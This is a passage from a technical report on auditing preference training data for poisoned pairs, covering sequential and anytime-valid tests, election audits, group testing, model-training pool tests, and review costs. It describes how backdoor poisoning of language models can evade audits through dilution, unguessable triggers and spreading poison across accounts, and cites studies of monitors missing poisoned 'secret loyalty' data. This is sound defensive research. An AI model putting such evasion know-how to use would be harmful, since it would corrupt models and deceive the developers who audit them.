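Klie and colleagues also tried fixed and sequential plans on two text datasets whose errors other researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003, in which annotators marked names of people, places and organisations, had errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.42%). IMDB, a set of film reviews marked as positive or negative, had 499 errors in 24,799 reviews (2.01%).

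Under their strict standard, a 1% error rate was acceptable and a 3% rate was rejectable, with a 1% risk of rejecting good data and a 10% risk of accepting bad data. The relaxed standard raised the error rates to 2% and 5%, and the risks to 5% and 20%.

For each standard, they compared three kinds of plan. In single sampling, the inspector reads one sample of fixed size. In double sampling, the inspector reads a smaller sample first and takes a second only if the result is unclear. In one strict double sampling plan for batches of 1,000, the inspector reads 298 items, accepts the batch if it has up to 4 errors, rejects it if it has more than 11, and otherwise reads another 298. In sequential sampling, the inspector applies Wald's test after each item. They simulated each plan 1,000 times and recorded the average number of checks.

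| Plan | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double, reading both samples in full | 720 | 314 | 758 | 350 |
| Double, stopping early in the second | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential, no maximum | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, with a maximum | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

The saving on CoNLL was large, from 585 checks to 92, because its error rate was more than twice the rate the strict standard was designed to reject. IMDB's error rate was midway between the strict standard's two rates, where Wald's test is slow, and the saving was only about a third, from 682 checks to 462. The IMDB verdicts were also inconclusive.

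IMDB took 620 checks under the relaxed standard, but Wald's formula predicts about 110 at its error rate, which was almost exactly the acceptable 2%. Klie and colleagues also found that this version of the plan, unlike the others, did not accept most samples. A correct test with a 5% risk of rejecting good data should have accepted nearly all of them. The long runs probably come from the way they computed the boundaries for a finite dataset, so they are poor evidence against sequential testing.

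These sample sizes don't apply to poisoned items, because the rejectable rates of 3% and 5% are 12 and 20 times the contamination rate in the running example. The pattern still holds that checking one pair at a time saves a lot of work on clearly bad data and little on borderline data.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Wald's test lets the auditor stop early only at its boundaries. Real audits also stop because the money runs out or a release date arrives, and sometimes continue because the result looks borderline. An auditor who runs an ordinary fixed-sample test after every pair and stops at the first significant result will reject far too many clean datasets. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that checking an ordinary p-value indefinitely makes a false rejection certain.

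A remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets. Imagine that the auditor starts with one dollar and bets, before each check, that the dataset has more flags than a clean one should. The odds are set so that no betting strategy makes money on average if the dataset is clean. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars on a clean dataset is then at most α. An auditor who rejects a dataset only if their wealth reaches 20 dollars will therefore reject a clean one at most 5% of the time, no matter how often they look or why they stop.

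Wald's likelihood ratio is one such bet, and Zhou and colleagues use it as the simplest of their tests. In the example with a 1% background rate, a flag multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and an unflagged pair multiplies it by about 0.9975. The average factor for a clean dataset is 0.01 × 1.25 + 0.99 × 0.9975, which is 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average.

To pass a dataset, the auditor must instead bet against the claim that it contains at least D* poisoned pairs. If an expert confirms every find, the auditor's wealth after n checks with no finds is 1 divided by the miss probability. For a target count of 250, it reaches 20 dollars at check 1,190.

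In this case, the auditor can therefore stop at any time without needing extra checks. An auditor who has to stop after 596 checks, having found no poisoned pairs, can still certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 500 pairs are poisoned. One who reaches 1,190 and has time left can continue to 2,950 and, if there are still no finds, certify fewer than 100. Choosing the stopping point later keeps the risk of a wrong certification under 5%. For example, if exactly 250 pairs are poisoned, the auditor can wrongly certify "fewer than 250" only if the first 1,190 checks find none of them, and the chance of that is under 5% whether or not the auditor continues.

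### Confidence sequences

Some auditors want a running estimate of how many pairs are bad. A confidence sequence gives a range after every check, with a guarantee that every one of those ranges contains the true number with, say, 95% probability overall. An ordinary confidence interval has its guarantee at only one sample size.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, built a confidence sequence for drawing items from a finite collection without repeats. The auditor starts with a working prior, which spreads probability over the possible numbers of bad items, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each check. A number drops out of the range once its updated probability falls to a twentieth of its starting value. The 95% guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong, although a bad prior makes the ranges wider. In their example of an urn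 with 650 green balls and 350 red ones, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most were green.

When poison is rare, the number of checks needed depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the auditor starts by treating every number of poisoned pairs from 0 to 100,000 as equally likely, and finds none. Under their formula, the range excludes 250 poisoned pairs only when the miss probability falls below 0.05/(n + 1), where n is the number of checks. This takes about 4,450 checks, most of them needed because the prior gives so much weight to heavily poisoned datasets, such as those that are 10% or 60% poisoned. With a prior that expects about 0.1% of pairs to be poisoned, the number falls to about 1,560. An auditor who wants to rule out a single count does better to bet directly against it and stop at 1,190.

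### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials have the most practical experience with these methods. A risk-limiting audit checks a reported result against randomly chosen paper ballots. Officials start by assuming that the reported winner lost, and they keep drawing ballots until the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit confirms a wrong winner, and it corresponds to the miss probability in an audit for poison.

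*Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) explains how the betting works. Auditors assign each ballot a number between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reported winner really won if the average over all ballots is above one half. A complicated election may need several such lists. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes a widely used test, ALPHA, that updates a separate score for each list after every ballot and approves the result once all the scores have passed 1/α. *RiLACS* (2021) found that auditors can stop significantly earlier if they use the reported vote totals to decide how much to bet. In an audit for poison, the target count similarly helps set the bets.

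The number of ballots depends mainly on the winner's margin. In November 2026, Texas began its first risk-limiting audit, which included a Senate race that the Democrat had won by 12 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). In a simple two-candidate race with that margin, each ballot for the winner could multiply the auditor's wealth by 1.12 and each ballot for the loser by 0.88. At a 5% risk limit, the audit would stop after about 415 ballots on average, even with ten million votes cast. With a 2-point margin, it would need about 15,000.

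Actual audits can be much larger because they cover many contests and follow state rules for drawing ballots. In Georgia's audit of the same elections, officials hand-counted more than a million ballots across 20 contests, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The hand count matched the reported result in 99.98% of the places where a voter could make a choice.

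Small discrepancies can do more harm in a preference dataset than in an election. A few wrong ballots can't overturn a clear win. A dataset with 250 poisoned pairs in 100,000 would match its clean version in 99.75% of pairs, yet similar shares of poison have been enough to plant a backdoor. Election auditors can also do a full count if necessary, which is rarely practical for a preference dataset.

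### Recent uses on AI data

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to labelled data. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to estimate the share of wrong species labels to within 2 percentage points, with a guarantee that held whenever they stopped checking. Their method needed a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

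Their method groups records by label and camera station, predicts each group's error rate, and has experts check mostly records from large groups where the prediction is uncertain. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Bad predictions make the audit slower but don't invalidate it. On three public datasets of images and text, this sampling method also needed fewer checks than random sampling.

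*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used real preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Language models judged every comparison, and the method used their judgements to choose which comparisons also needed a human label. The method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method.

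Both studies estimate common quantities. A margin of 2 percentage points is eight times the contamination rate in the running example, so the estimate would look the same whether the dataset contained 250 poisoned pairs or none. No published audit seems to use a sequential test to look for poisoned preference pairs.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) is the closest work on deliberate tampering, though it studies rankings rather than training. Khosravi and Huo bet on the claim that one model beats another and limit the size of each bet, so a single forged vote can multiply the wealth by at most a known factor. Dividing the wealth by that factor repeatedly shows how many forged votes the claim could withstand. On 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models withstood about 2,000 forged votes. An attacker who can see genuine votes and then change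 them does about twice as much damage per vote.

A ranking can stay accurate despite that much tampering because it averages over all the votes, and the honest votes outweigh the forged ones. Honest pairs offer much less protection against a backdoor, since they may never contain its trigger. An auditor who uses the ranking method could certify that a dataset's overall preferences are sound while a few hundred pairs still train a backdoor into the model.

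## Can many pairs be tested at once?

In every plan so far, reviewers judge pairs one at a time. Group testing instead applies one test to a whole pool of pairs to find out whether any are bad. With a perfect test, an auditor could learn in one step whether a dataset contains poison, but it is hard to find a test that works on a pool of preference data. The most direct test is to train a model on the pool. This can fail when each pool holds only part of the poison, and it can't expose a backdoor unless the auditor guesses the trigger.

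### Dorfman's blood tests

During the Second World War, the US authorities wanted to find every man with syphilis among those called up for service, and a laboratory tested each man's blood sample separately. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. If the result is negative, one test clears all of them. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each man's leftover blood separately. Dorfman contrasted this with factory sampling, which can show whether a lot is bad enough to reject but can't remove every bad item.

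Suppose the laboratory divides N items into pools of s, and a share p of the items is bad. There are N/s pools to test. A pool tests positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s, and each positive pool requires s more tests. The expected total is

tests = N/s + N(1 − (1 − p)^s)

Testing 100,000 pairs in pools of 20 takes 5,000 first-round tests. If 0.25% of the pairs are poisoned, about 244 pools contain poison, and retesting each pair in those pools takes about 4,880 more tests. The total is about 9,900, a tenth of what testing every pair separately would take. Larger pools need fewer first-round tests but more retests, and a pool size of 20 comes close to minimizing the total. In the worst case, with all 250 poisoned pairs in different pools, the total is 10,000.

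Pooling saves more tests when bad items are rarer. In Dorfman's table, the best pool size saves 80% of the tests when 1% of people are infected, 28% when 15% are, and 1% when 30% are.

### Finding every poisoned pair, or any at all

No scheme can reliably find all 250 poisoned pairs with fewer than about 2,500 tests. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, explain this limit by counting. Each test has two possible results, so T tests have 2^T possible combinations of results. There are C(N, D) ways to choose which D of the N pairs are poisoned, and the auditor can tell them apart only if each produces a different combination. Therefore

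T ≥ log₂ C(N, D)

For 250 poisoned pairs in 100,000, this gives 2,516 tests. With ten fewer tests, the chance of identifying the right 250 is at most about one in a thousand.

A method called binary splitting comes close to the limit. The auditor divides the dataset into 250 pools of 400 and tests each one. If a pool is positive, the auditor tests half of it. If that half is negative, the poison must be in the other half, which then needs no test. Repeated halving finds one poisoned pair in at most nine further tests. The auditor removes that pair and retests the rest of the pool, repeating the process until the pool tests negative. The whole dataset takes at most 2,750 tests.

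An auditor who only wants to know whether the dataset contains any poison needs far less information. One perfect test of all 100,000 pairs together gives the answer. If the test is positive, the auditor can find one poisoned pair with 17 more tests by repeatedly halving the pool, and an expert can then read that pair to confirm it. These 18 perfect tests could replace the 1,190 checks, and they would also detect a lone poisoned pair, which the checks would almost certainly miss.

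### Fixed pools and unreliable tests

Dorfman's scheme and binary splitting are adaptive, meaning that later pools depend on earlier results. In a non-adaptive design, the auditor chooses all the pools in advance, so the tests can run at the same time. Each item typically goes into several random pools. Any item that appears in a negative pool is clean, and items that appear only in positive pools may be poisoned.

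A non-adaptive design needs relatively few extra tests if the auditor accepts a small chance of error. A formula for large datasets in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) implies that finding every poisoned pair in the running example would take about a third more tests than an adaptive design. Certainty requires many more. A design that guarantees every honest pair a place in at least one clean pool, whichever 250 pairs are poisoned, needs more than 54,000 tests.

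Real tests also make mistakes. In the simplest model that Aldridge and colleagues describe, each result is wrong with probability ρ. A test then provides at most 1 − h(ρ) bits of information, where h(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ). An error rate of 5% raises the minimum number of tests needed to find all 250 poisoned pairs from about 2,500 to about 3,500, and a rate of 10% raises it to about 4,700.

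In the dilution model, each bad item independently fails to show up with probability ϑ, so a test misses a pool containing ℓ bad items with probability ϑ^ℓ. A pool with many bad items is therefore likely to be caught even if each one is hard to detect. If each poisoned pair had only a 2% chance of showing up, a single test of the whole dataset in the running example would still detect poison more than 99% of the time. Splitting the dataset into five pools and testing each would give the same overall chance of detection, because each poisoned pair would still be tested once.

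### What could replace the blood test?

Dorfman gave two conditions for group testing to save money. Bad items must be rare, and observing a group must be cheaper than observing its members separately. Preference data meet the first condition but not necessarily the second. A person checking a pool of 20 pairs still has to read every pair, and a language model that judges them in one prompt still has to process all their text.

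Pooling also doesn't change how much of the dataset an auditor has to cover. The auditor still needs 1,190 random pairs for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, which means 60 pools of 20. Pooling saves work only if testing a pool takes less work than reading 20 pairs, and testing the entire dataset at once has to take less work than reading 1,190.

A single test that takes little computation can check all 100,000 pairs at once, but only for whether anyone has changed the file. The test uses a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The code almost certainly changes if any character in the file does. Aldridge and colleagues list detecting changed files as an application of group testing, in which hashes of combinations of files reveal which ones have changed. If a supplier publishes a hash of the finished dataset through a channel that the attacker doesn't control, the developer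 can compute the hash again and compare the two. This would expose someone who edits a public copy before others download it, but not poison that was already there when the supplier computed the hash.

Several images can be tested at once by mixing them into one. Aldridge and colleagues describe work by Liang and Zou, who combined up to 16 images, for example by averaging their pixels, and ran the result through a neural network to check whether any of them contained a particular object. There is no equally obvious way to average text, and the method requires specifying in advance what to detect.

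Counting words takes less effort as a way to examine a pool of text. The most useful pools contain all the pairs whose prompts share a particular phrase, rather than a random selection. Suppose that honest marks favour the more compliant answer half the time. If 25 prompts share a phrase, the chance that the compliant answer wins every time by luck is about one in 34 million. Such a result would stand out even among a million phrases, and an attack with 250 pairs and a fixed trigger phrase would produce a much stronger one.

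However, honest marks on similar prompts often agree for good reasons. When a prompt asks how to make a weapon, for instance, people may consistently prefer a refusal. The count would also flag harmless phrases, which an expert would have to investigate, and it would miss a trigger that has no fixed wording, such as a style of writing.

### Training models on random subsets

A more direct test is to train a small model on a pool and see how it behaves. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, used this idea to find poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers and of a model that judged product reviews. They started from a wrong prediction, such as the model putting an image with a small red square in the attacker's chosen category, and looked for the training examples responsible.

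The method is in effect a non-adaptive group test with a numerical result. It picks a probability at random, includes each training example in a subset with that probability, trains a model on the subset, and records how strongly the model makes the wrong prediction. After many repetitions with subsets of different sizes, a regression estimates how much each example's presence strengthens the wrong prediction. The regression assumes that only a few examples matter, so it can work with fewer models than examples. To limit false positives, it also includes dummy variables that can't affect the result, and it flags an example only if its estimated effect clearly exceeds those of the dummies.

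The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method flagged. Some models started from one already trained on all the data, so each took less compute to train.

| Training data | Items tested | Poisoned items | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, from scratch | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
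| CIFAR-10 photographs, from an existing model | 50,000 images | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, from an existing model | 5,025 web sources | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, from an existing model | 1,000 groups by user | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The accusations were reliable, but they required very many models. The number needed grows in proportion to k·log₂N, where k is the number of poisoned items. With the same multiplier as in the second row, finding 250 poisoned pairs among 100,000 would take about 100,000 models, or one for every pair. Reading every pair might well take less work.

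Detection needs only one model trained on the whole dataset, which the developer intends to produce anyway. An auditor might use a smaller model to save money, but it may not behave like the final one. In the *PoisonBench* experiments, models trained with the same share of poison differed greatly.

### Treating each contributor as a pool

The last two rows of the table involve far fewer models because Lin and colleagues tested groups of examples from the same source. They also tried two levels of grouping on the Amazon reviews, with 300 groups of 1,000 users each. Two-level grouping found 60% of the poisoned users with about 1,500 models and almost no false positives. Testing users without the larger groups found none with the same number of models.

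Grouping pairs by contributor suits preference data because it can keep an attacker's pairs together. If 100 contributors supply 1,000 pairs each and one of them supplies all 250 poisoned pairs, a quarter of that contributor's pairs are poisoned, compared with 0.25% of the whole dataset. Training a separate model on each contributor's pairs would process the same 100,000 pairs as training one model on everything. The advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the poisoned pairs over many accounts.

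*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applied group testing to contributors in federated learning, where several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and a central server combines them. To protect privacy, the server receives only the combined model from each group, so it has to test groups. The study put 15 organisations into eight overlapping groups of four. The server measured each group's model on 100 trusted examples, sorted the groups into clusters and treated the best-performing cluster as clean. It then used the pattern of results to identify and exclude organisations that were probably malicious.

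In one experiment, five of the 15 organisations labelled their pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model misclassified 38.4% of horses as deer. The more effective version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% achieved by excluding exactly those five organisations. Overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%.

The method did less well on medical images, where the attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. It cut the attackers' intended error from 38.7% to 17.7%, but average accuracy across the types of skin lesion fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute such losses to excluding honest organisations whose images were unusual. A contributor to a preference dataset who specialises in law or poetry could come under suspicion for the same reason. The method also needs some groups to be free of attackers, because it flags everyone if every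 group tests positive.

These conditions favoured a pooled test because a single attacker made up a quarter of a group and the test measured accuracy on the category under attack. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a pooled test would detect 250 poisoned pairs with an unknown purpose.

### When each pool holds too little poison

Dorfman noted that syphilis tests were sensitive enough to detect infection even in greatly diluted blood. But training a model on a pool of pairs may not reveal one poisoned pair, or even fifty. In experiments by Pathmanathan et al. and Souly et al., the smallest doses of poison had no visible effect.

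Suppose a model shows the attacker's behaviour only if its training data contain at least 200 poisoned pairs. Training on the whole dataset in the running example would reveal the attack. But if the auditor splits the dataset at random into five pools of 20,000 and trains a model on each, each pool gets about 50 poisoned pairs and all five models behave normally. The auditor would then clear a dataset that can corrupt the final model. Splitting it into halves doesn't work either, because each half gets only about 125 poisoned pairs. The dilution model, in which splitting does no harm, therefore doesn't describe this kind of test well.

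Lin and colleagues observed a threshold like this in the dataset with 50 poisoned photographs. Models trained on a random half of the data made the attacker's prediction as strongly as the model trained on all of it, but models trained on very small subsets didn't make it at all. The change came between 10% and 50% of the data, or roughly 5 to 25 poisoned images. The share of poison was about the same in every subset, so it alone can't explain the difference. The number of poisoned images might explain it, although models trained on very little data are also worse in general.

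Damaschke's *Threshold Group Testing* formalizes this problem. A test is positive if the pool contains at least u bad items and negative if it contains at most l. Between those thresholds, it can give either result. Testing items one at a time is useless when u is more than one, and repeated halving stops as soon as both halves test negative.

When there is no gap between the two limits, the auditor can divide the items into u + 1 parts and test pools that each leave out one part. Any u bad items occupy at most u parts, so at least one pool contains them all. The auditor keeps that pool and repeats. This works well when u is two or three. When u is 200, each of the first pools would contain 99.5% of the dataset, so training on one would take almost as much compute as training on the whole dataset. By Damaschke's formula, finding the first 200 poisoned pairs could take about 460,000 tests.

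A gap between the limits causes errors that no number of tests can remove. Pathmanathan and colleagues' results might suggest that l is 43 and u is 212. With those limits, even if every possible pool were tested, the worst possible answers would still be consistent with a wrong set of pairs, which could leave out 168 of the 250 poisoned pairs and include 168 honest ones instead.

One way to turn a threshold test back into an ordinary one is to add known bad items to every pool, so that a single unknown one reaches the threshold. For preference data, the auditor would have to add 199 poisoned pairs that teach the same behaviour with the same trigger, which requires already knowing the attack. The 200th pair would also have to make a visible difference, and real models are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold.

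The other way is to repeat items. Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing*, point out that including each item t times in a test has the same effect as lowering the threshold from t to one. An auditor could repeat items by making several training passes over a pool. Extra passes do seem to strengthen poison, so five passes over a pool with 50 poisoned pairs might work like one pass over 250. But five passes over a fifth of the dataset take as much compute as one pass over all of it, so testing all five pools would take five times as much.

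Recent theory is more encouraging about the number of tests than about the size of the pools. Van der Hofstad and colleagues found that a threshold doesn't necessarily increase the number of tests and can even reduce it. By their formula, a threshold of two would save about a quarter of the tests in a non-adaptive design with the proportions of the running example. However, the best pools contain close to the threshold number of bad items on average, for example 9.7 to 9.9 for a threshold of ten. If the same pattern held for a threshold of 200, each pool would need about 80% of the dataset. Counting tests makes sense for blood, where a large pool costs about as much to analyse as a small one, but training takes more compute as the pool grows.

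Laboratories that pooled COVID samples had a related problem, because mixing eight samples reduces the virus from one infected person to an eighth of its original concentration. PCR tests roughly double the viral material in each cycle, so detection should take three extra cycles. *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling of 133,816 SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR tests* reports an average of 2.9 extra cycles across 902 pools with one positive sample. The test had a limit of 40 cycles, so the laboratory expected to miss people whose samples needed more than 37 on their own. It still caught many of them, typically because the same pool contained a stronger positive sample.

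A laboratory can reduce this loss by using smaller pools, in which fewer healthy samples dilute the infected one. But if a model reacts to the number of poisoned pairs, smaller random pools increase the loss because each contains fewer of them.

If models react to the share of poisoned pairs instead, each random pool of 20,000 would still be about 0.25% poisoned and should behave like the full dataset, so an auditor could save money by training on just one pool. But all the pools would test positive, so the results would not show where the poison was. To find it, the auditor would need pools with different shares of poison, such as pools grouped by contributor. Whether number or share matters is still unknown, and the answer affects pooled tests even more than random sampling.

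### Guessing the trigger

Even a model trained on all 250 poisoned pairs can behave normally until someone types the trigger. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a wrong prediction on an input that contained the trigger. In one experiment, they planted three attacks in the same dataset, each with its own trigger and 20 poisoned images. When they investigated a wrong prediction caused by one attack, their method picked out that attack's images with 96–97% precision and 66–90% recall. This is useful for tracing a known failure to its source, but an auditor who checks a dataset before anyone has trained on it has no failure to start from.

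Testing one possible trigger on a trained model takes little compute, but there are too many possible triggers to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Let q be the probability that the auditor's list contains neither the real trigger nor anything resembling it. The audit will miss the poison with probability at least q, however many models the auditor trains. Reviewers who cannot recognize a whole type of poison face the same limit.

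Correctly guessing the trigger often makes the pooled test unnecessary. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search finds every pair that contains it, and an expert can read those pairs. Training a model is more useful when a text search can't match the trigger, such as when it is a topic or a style of writing.

Training a model on the dataset may also help detect attacks without a trigger, such as Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack that makes a model promote a company, because these change the answers to ordinary prompts. An auditor could train one model on the suspect dataset and another on trusted data, ask both the same few thousand questions, and compare how often they mention each company. The auditor wouldn't have to guess which company was promoted, but would have to think of counting mentions of companies. An unusual count wouldn't prove tampering, since honest annotators may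 like a product. An expert would therefore have to read the pairs that mention it.

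## What does expert review cost, and can automatic screening reduce it?

Every plan so far needs an expert to read pairs. In the running example, 1,190 checks cost about $10,000 at plausible prices. Screening uses a cheap automatic check of every pair to choose which ones experts read. With screening, experts can find some kinds of poison after reading a few dozen pairs. But it hardly reduces the cost of certifying a dataset, because the auditor can't be sure that the screen detects the attacker's kind of poison.

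### A cost formula

Suppose that r people each read n pairs, taking t minutes per pair at an hourly rate of w. They send a share f of the pairs to an adjudicator, who spends t′ minutes on each at an hourly rate of w′. Then

cost = n × (r·t·w + f·t′·w′) / 60

If one reader spends 5 minutes on each pair and is paid $100 an hour, each check costs $8.33 before adjudication. The 1,190 checks would take 99 hours and cost about $9,900. The plan that counts raw flags requires about 16,000 checks, which would cost $133,000. Reading the whole dataset would cost $833,000, more than the $500,000 data contract that Lambert describes.

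Adjudication is cheap only if flags are rare. The earlier two-stage plan, in which the two reviewers together recognise 72% of poisoned pairs, needs 1,650 first readings, which cost $13,750. If an adjudicator takes half an hour per flag at $150 an hour, a background flag rate of 1% adds about $1,300 for about 17 flags on unpoisoned pairs, while the 82.2% rate for PKU-SafeRLHF adds about $102,000.

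### What experts charge and how long they take

Published times per pair range from seconds to ten minutes. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute on average to choose an answer, and about six minutes in total once they had talked through their reasons. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a much smaller difference, with 419 seconds for a simple choice and 455 when annotators also marked good and bad passages in detail. Its questions were deliberately hard and its answers long, so most of the time was probably spent reading. Checking existing work can be faster than producing it. For *MRMR* (2025), a set of expert-level test questions, annotating a question took 10 minutes and validating one took 4.

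None of these people were looking for sabotage, which could take longer than choosing the better answer. Five minutes is a reasonable guess for answers of moderate length.

Pay varies even more. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. For law, medicine and finance, the same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24. Lawyers hired to compare and grade legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered attorneys $400. These are mostly payments to workers, and a developer who hires through a platform also pays the platform's margin.

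*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a low estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated preference pair. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so 16,000 checks would take them between five and eight weeks. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people who compared pieces of code and explained their choices earned about €15 an hour and were expected to complete six pairs an hour, which is about €2.50 per pair.

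The table applies three prices to plans from earlier sections, with one reader per pair and no adjudication.

| Plan | Checks | 1 minute at $50 an hour | 5 minutes at $100 | 7 minutes at $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 250, flawless reviewer | 1,190 | $1,000 | $9,900 | $56,000 |
| Target of 100, flawless reviewer | 2,950 | $2,500 | $24,600 | $138,000 |
| Target of 50, flawless reviewer | 5,815 | $4,800 | $48,500 | $271,000 |
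| Target of 250, counting raw flags (1% background) | 16,000 | $13,000 | $133,000 | $747,000 |
| Every pair | 100,000 | $83,000 | $833,000 | $4.7 million |

An auditor should compare readers by their price per pair divided by their sensitivity, because less sensitive readers need larger samples. A reader who charges $0.83 per pair and recognises 10% of poisoned pairs needs 11,900 checks. That costs $9,900, the same as a flawless reader at $8.33 per pair.

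### Deming's all-or-none rule

Under certain conditions, a manufacturer's cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes this rule, which comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*.

The reasoning is simple. Suppose that inspecting an item costs k₁, that using a bad one costs k₂, and that a share p of the items is bad. If a factory inspects n of N items and removes the bad ones it finds, the expected cost is

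n·k₁ + (N − n)·p·k₂

The total cost changes linearly with n, so it is lowest at one end of the range. The factory should inspect everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and nothing if p is smaller.

The rule gives strange results when applied to poison. Suppose one dataset in ten contains 250 poisoned pairs, and training on such a dataset does $10 million of damage, or $40,000 per poisoned pair if divided equally. On average, 0.025% of pairs are poisoned, so leaving a pair unread costs $10 in expected damage, while reading it costs $8.33. Under the rule, reviewers would therefore read all 100,000 pairs, for $833,000. If the damage were $5 million, leaving a pair unread would cost only $5, so reviewers would read nothing, and the expected loss would be $500,000.

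Using k₂ assumes that harm adds up item by item, as it does when 100 faulty parts ruin about 100 products. Poisoned pairs may do no harm until there are enough of them, in which case no single cost per pair describes the damage. If an attack needs 200 pairs to work and the dataset contains 250, removing 60 could prevent all the damage, while removing 40 could prevent none.

The rule also treats inspection as a way to remove bad items one at a time. In an audit for poison, one confirmed find is enough to reject the whole dataset. If π is the chance that the dataset is poisoned and L is the damage, the expected cost is closer to

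n·k₁ + π·L·(1 − n/N)^D

The combined cost of reading and expected loss falls steeply over the first few hundred checks and later starts to rise slowly. For damage of $10 million, the sample size that minimizes this total is about 2,265 pairs, which cost $18,900 to read and leave an expected loss of about $3,300. For $5 million, it is about 1,990 pairs. These figures ignore the price of a replacement dataset, and both π and L are guesses. Still, a 5% miss probability seems too high when the stakes are this large. At $10 million, it leaves an expected loss of $50,000, and spending another $9,000 on reading would remove most of that loss.

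Deming's rule works best for a supplier with a steady, known defect rate, because a sample then gives no new information about the remaining items. Sampling is worthwhile when quality is erratic, and poisoning is an extreme case, since most datasets presumably contain no poisoned pairs and a few contain hundreds.

### Why precision falls when poison is rare

Software can check every pair for far less than an expert would charge. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* describes the cost of its language-model calls as negligible compared with that of its annotators. The main expense is paying experts to review the pairs the software flags.

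That expense depends on the screen's precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned. If the screen has sensitivity s, flags a share b of honest pairs, and works on data with contamination rate p,

precision = s·p / (s·p + b·(1 − p))

A screen that catches 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones has a precision of 91% when 10% of the data is poisoned. When only 0.25% is poisoned, its precision falls to 18%. Researchers usually test detectors on data with far more poison than that, so the precision they report needs to be recalculated for the lower rate.

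### Screening text

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a language-model monitor on mixtures of ordinary chatbot conversations and poisoned training conversations. The poisoned ones encouraged extreme acts, such as political violence, in favour of one politician. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 100 random transcripts from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

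When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the monitor gave its top rating to 7 transcripts, 5 of which were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were poisoned, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3. Lamerton and Roger don't report how many poisoned transcripts got lower ratings, but the three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned transcripts. The monitor therefore gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned transcripts and 2% of the honest ones.

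At those rates, screening the running example would flag about 2,250 pairs, of which about 100 would be poisoned, a precision of about 5%. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine correct flags and six false ones. It may also be optimistic, because calls for political violence stand out among everyday conversations, while many honest pairs in safety datasets contain harmful answers.

Poison that looks ordinary is much harder to detect. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack that makes a model leak other users' training examples. In each poisoned example, the instruction is to write a question on some topic, and the response is a normal mathematics question. They mixed 100 of these with 5,040 honest examples and tried ten filter set-ups. Nine used software that looks for unusual text in the instruction, the response or both.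 The tenth used a language model to judge each example's quality and safety.

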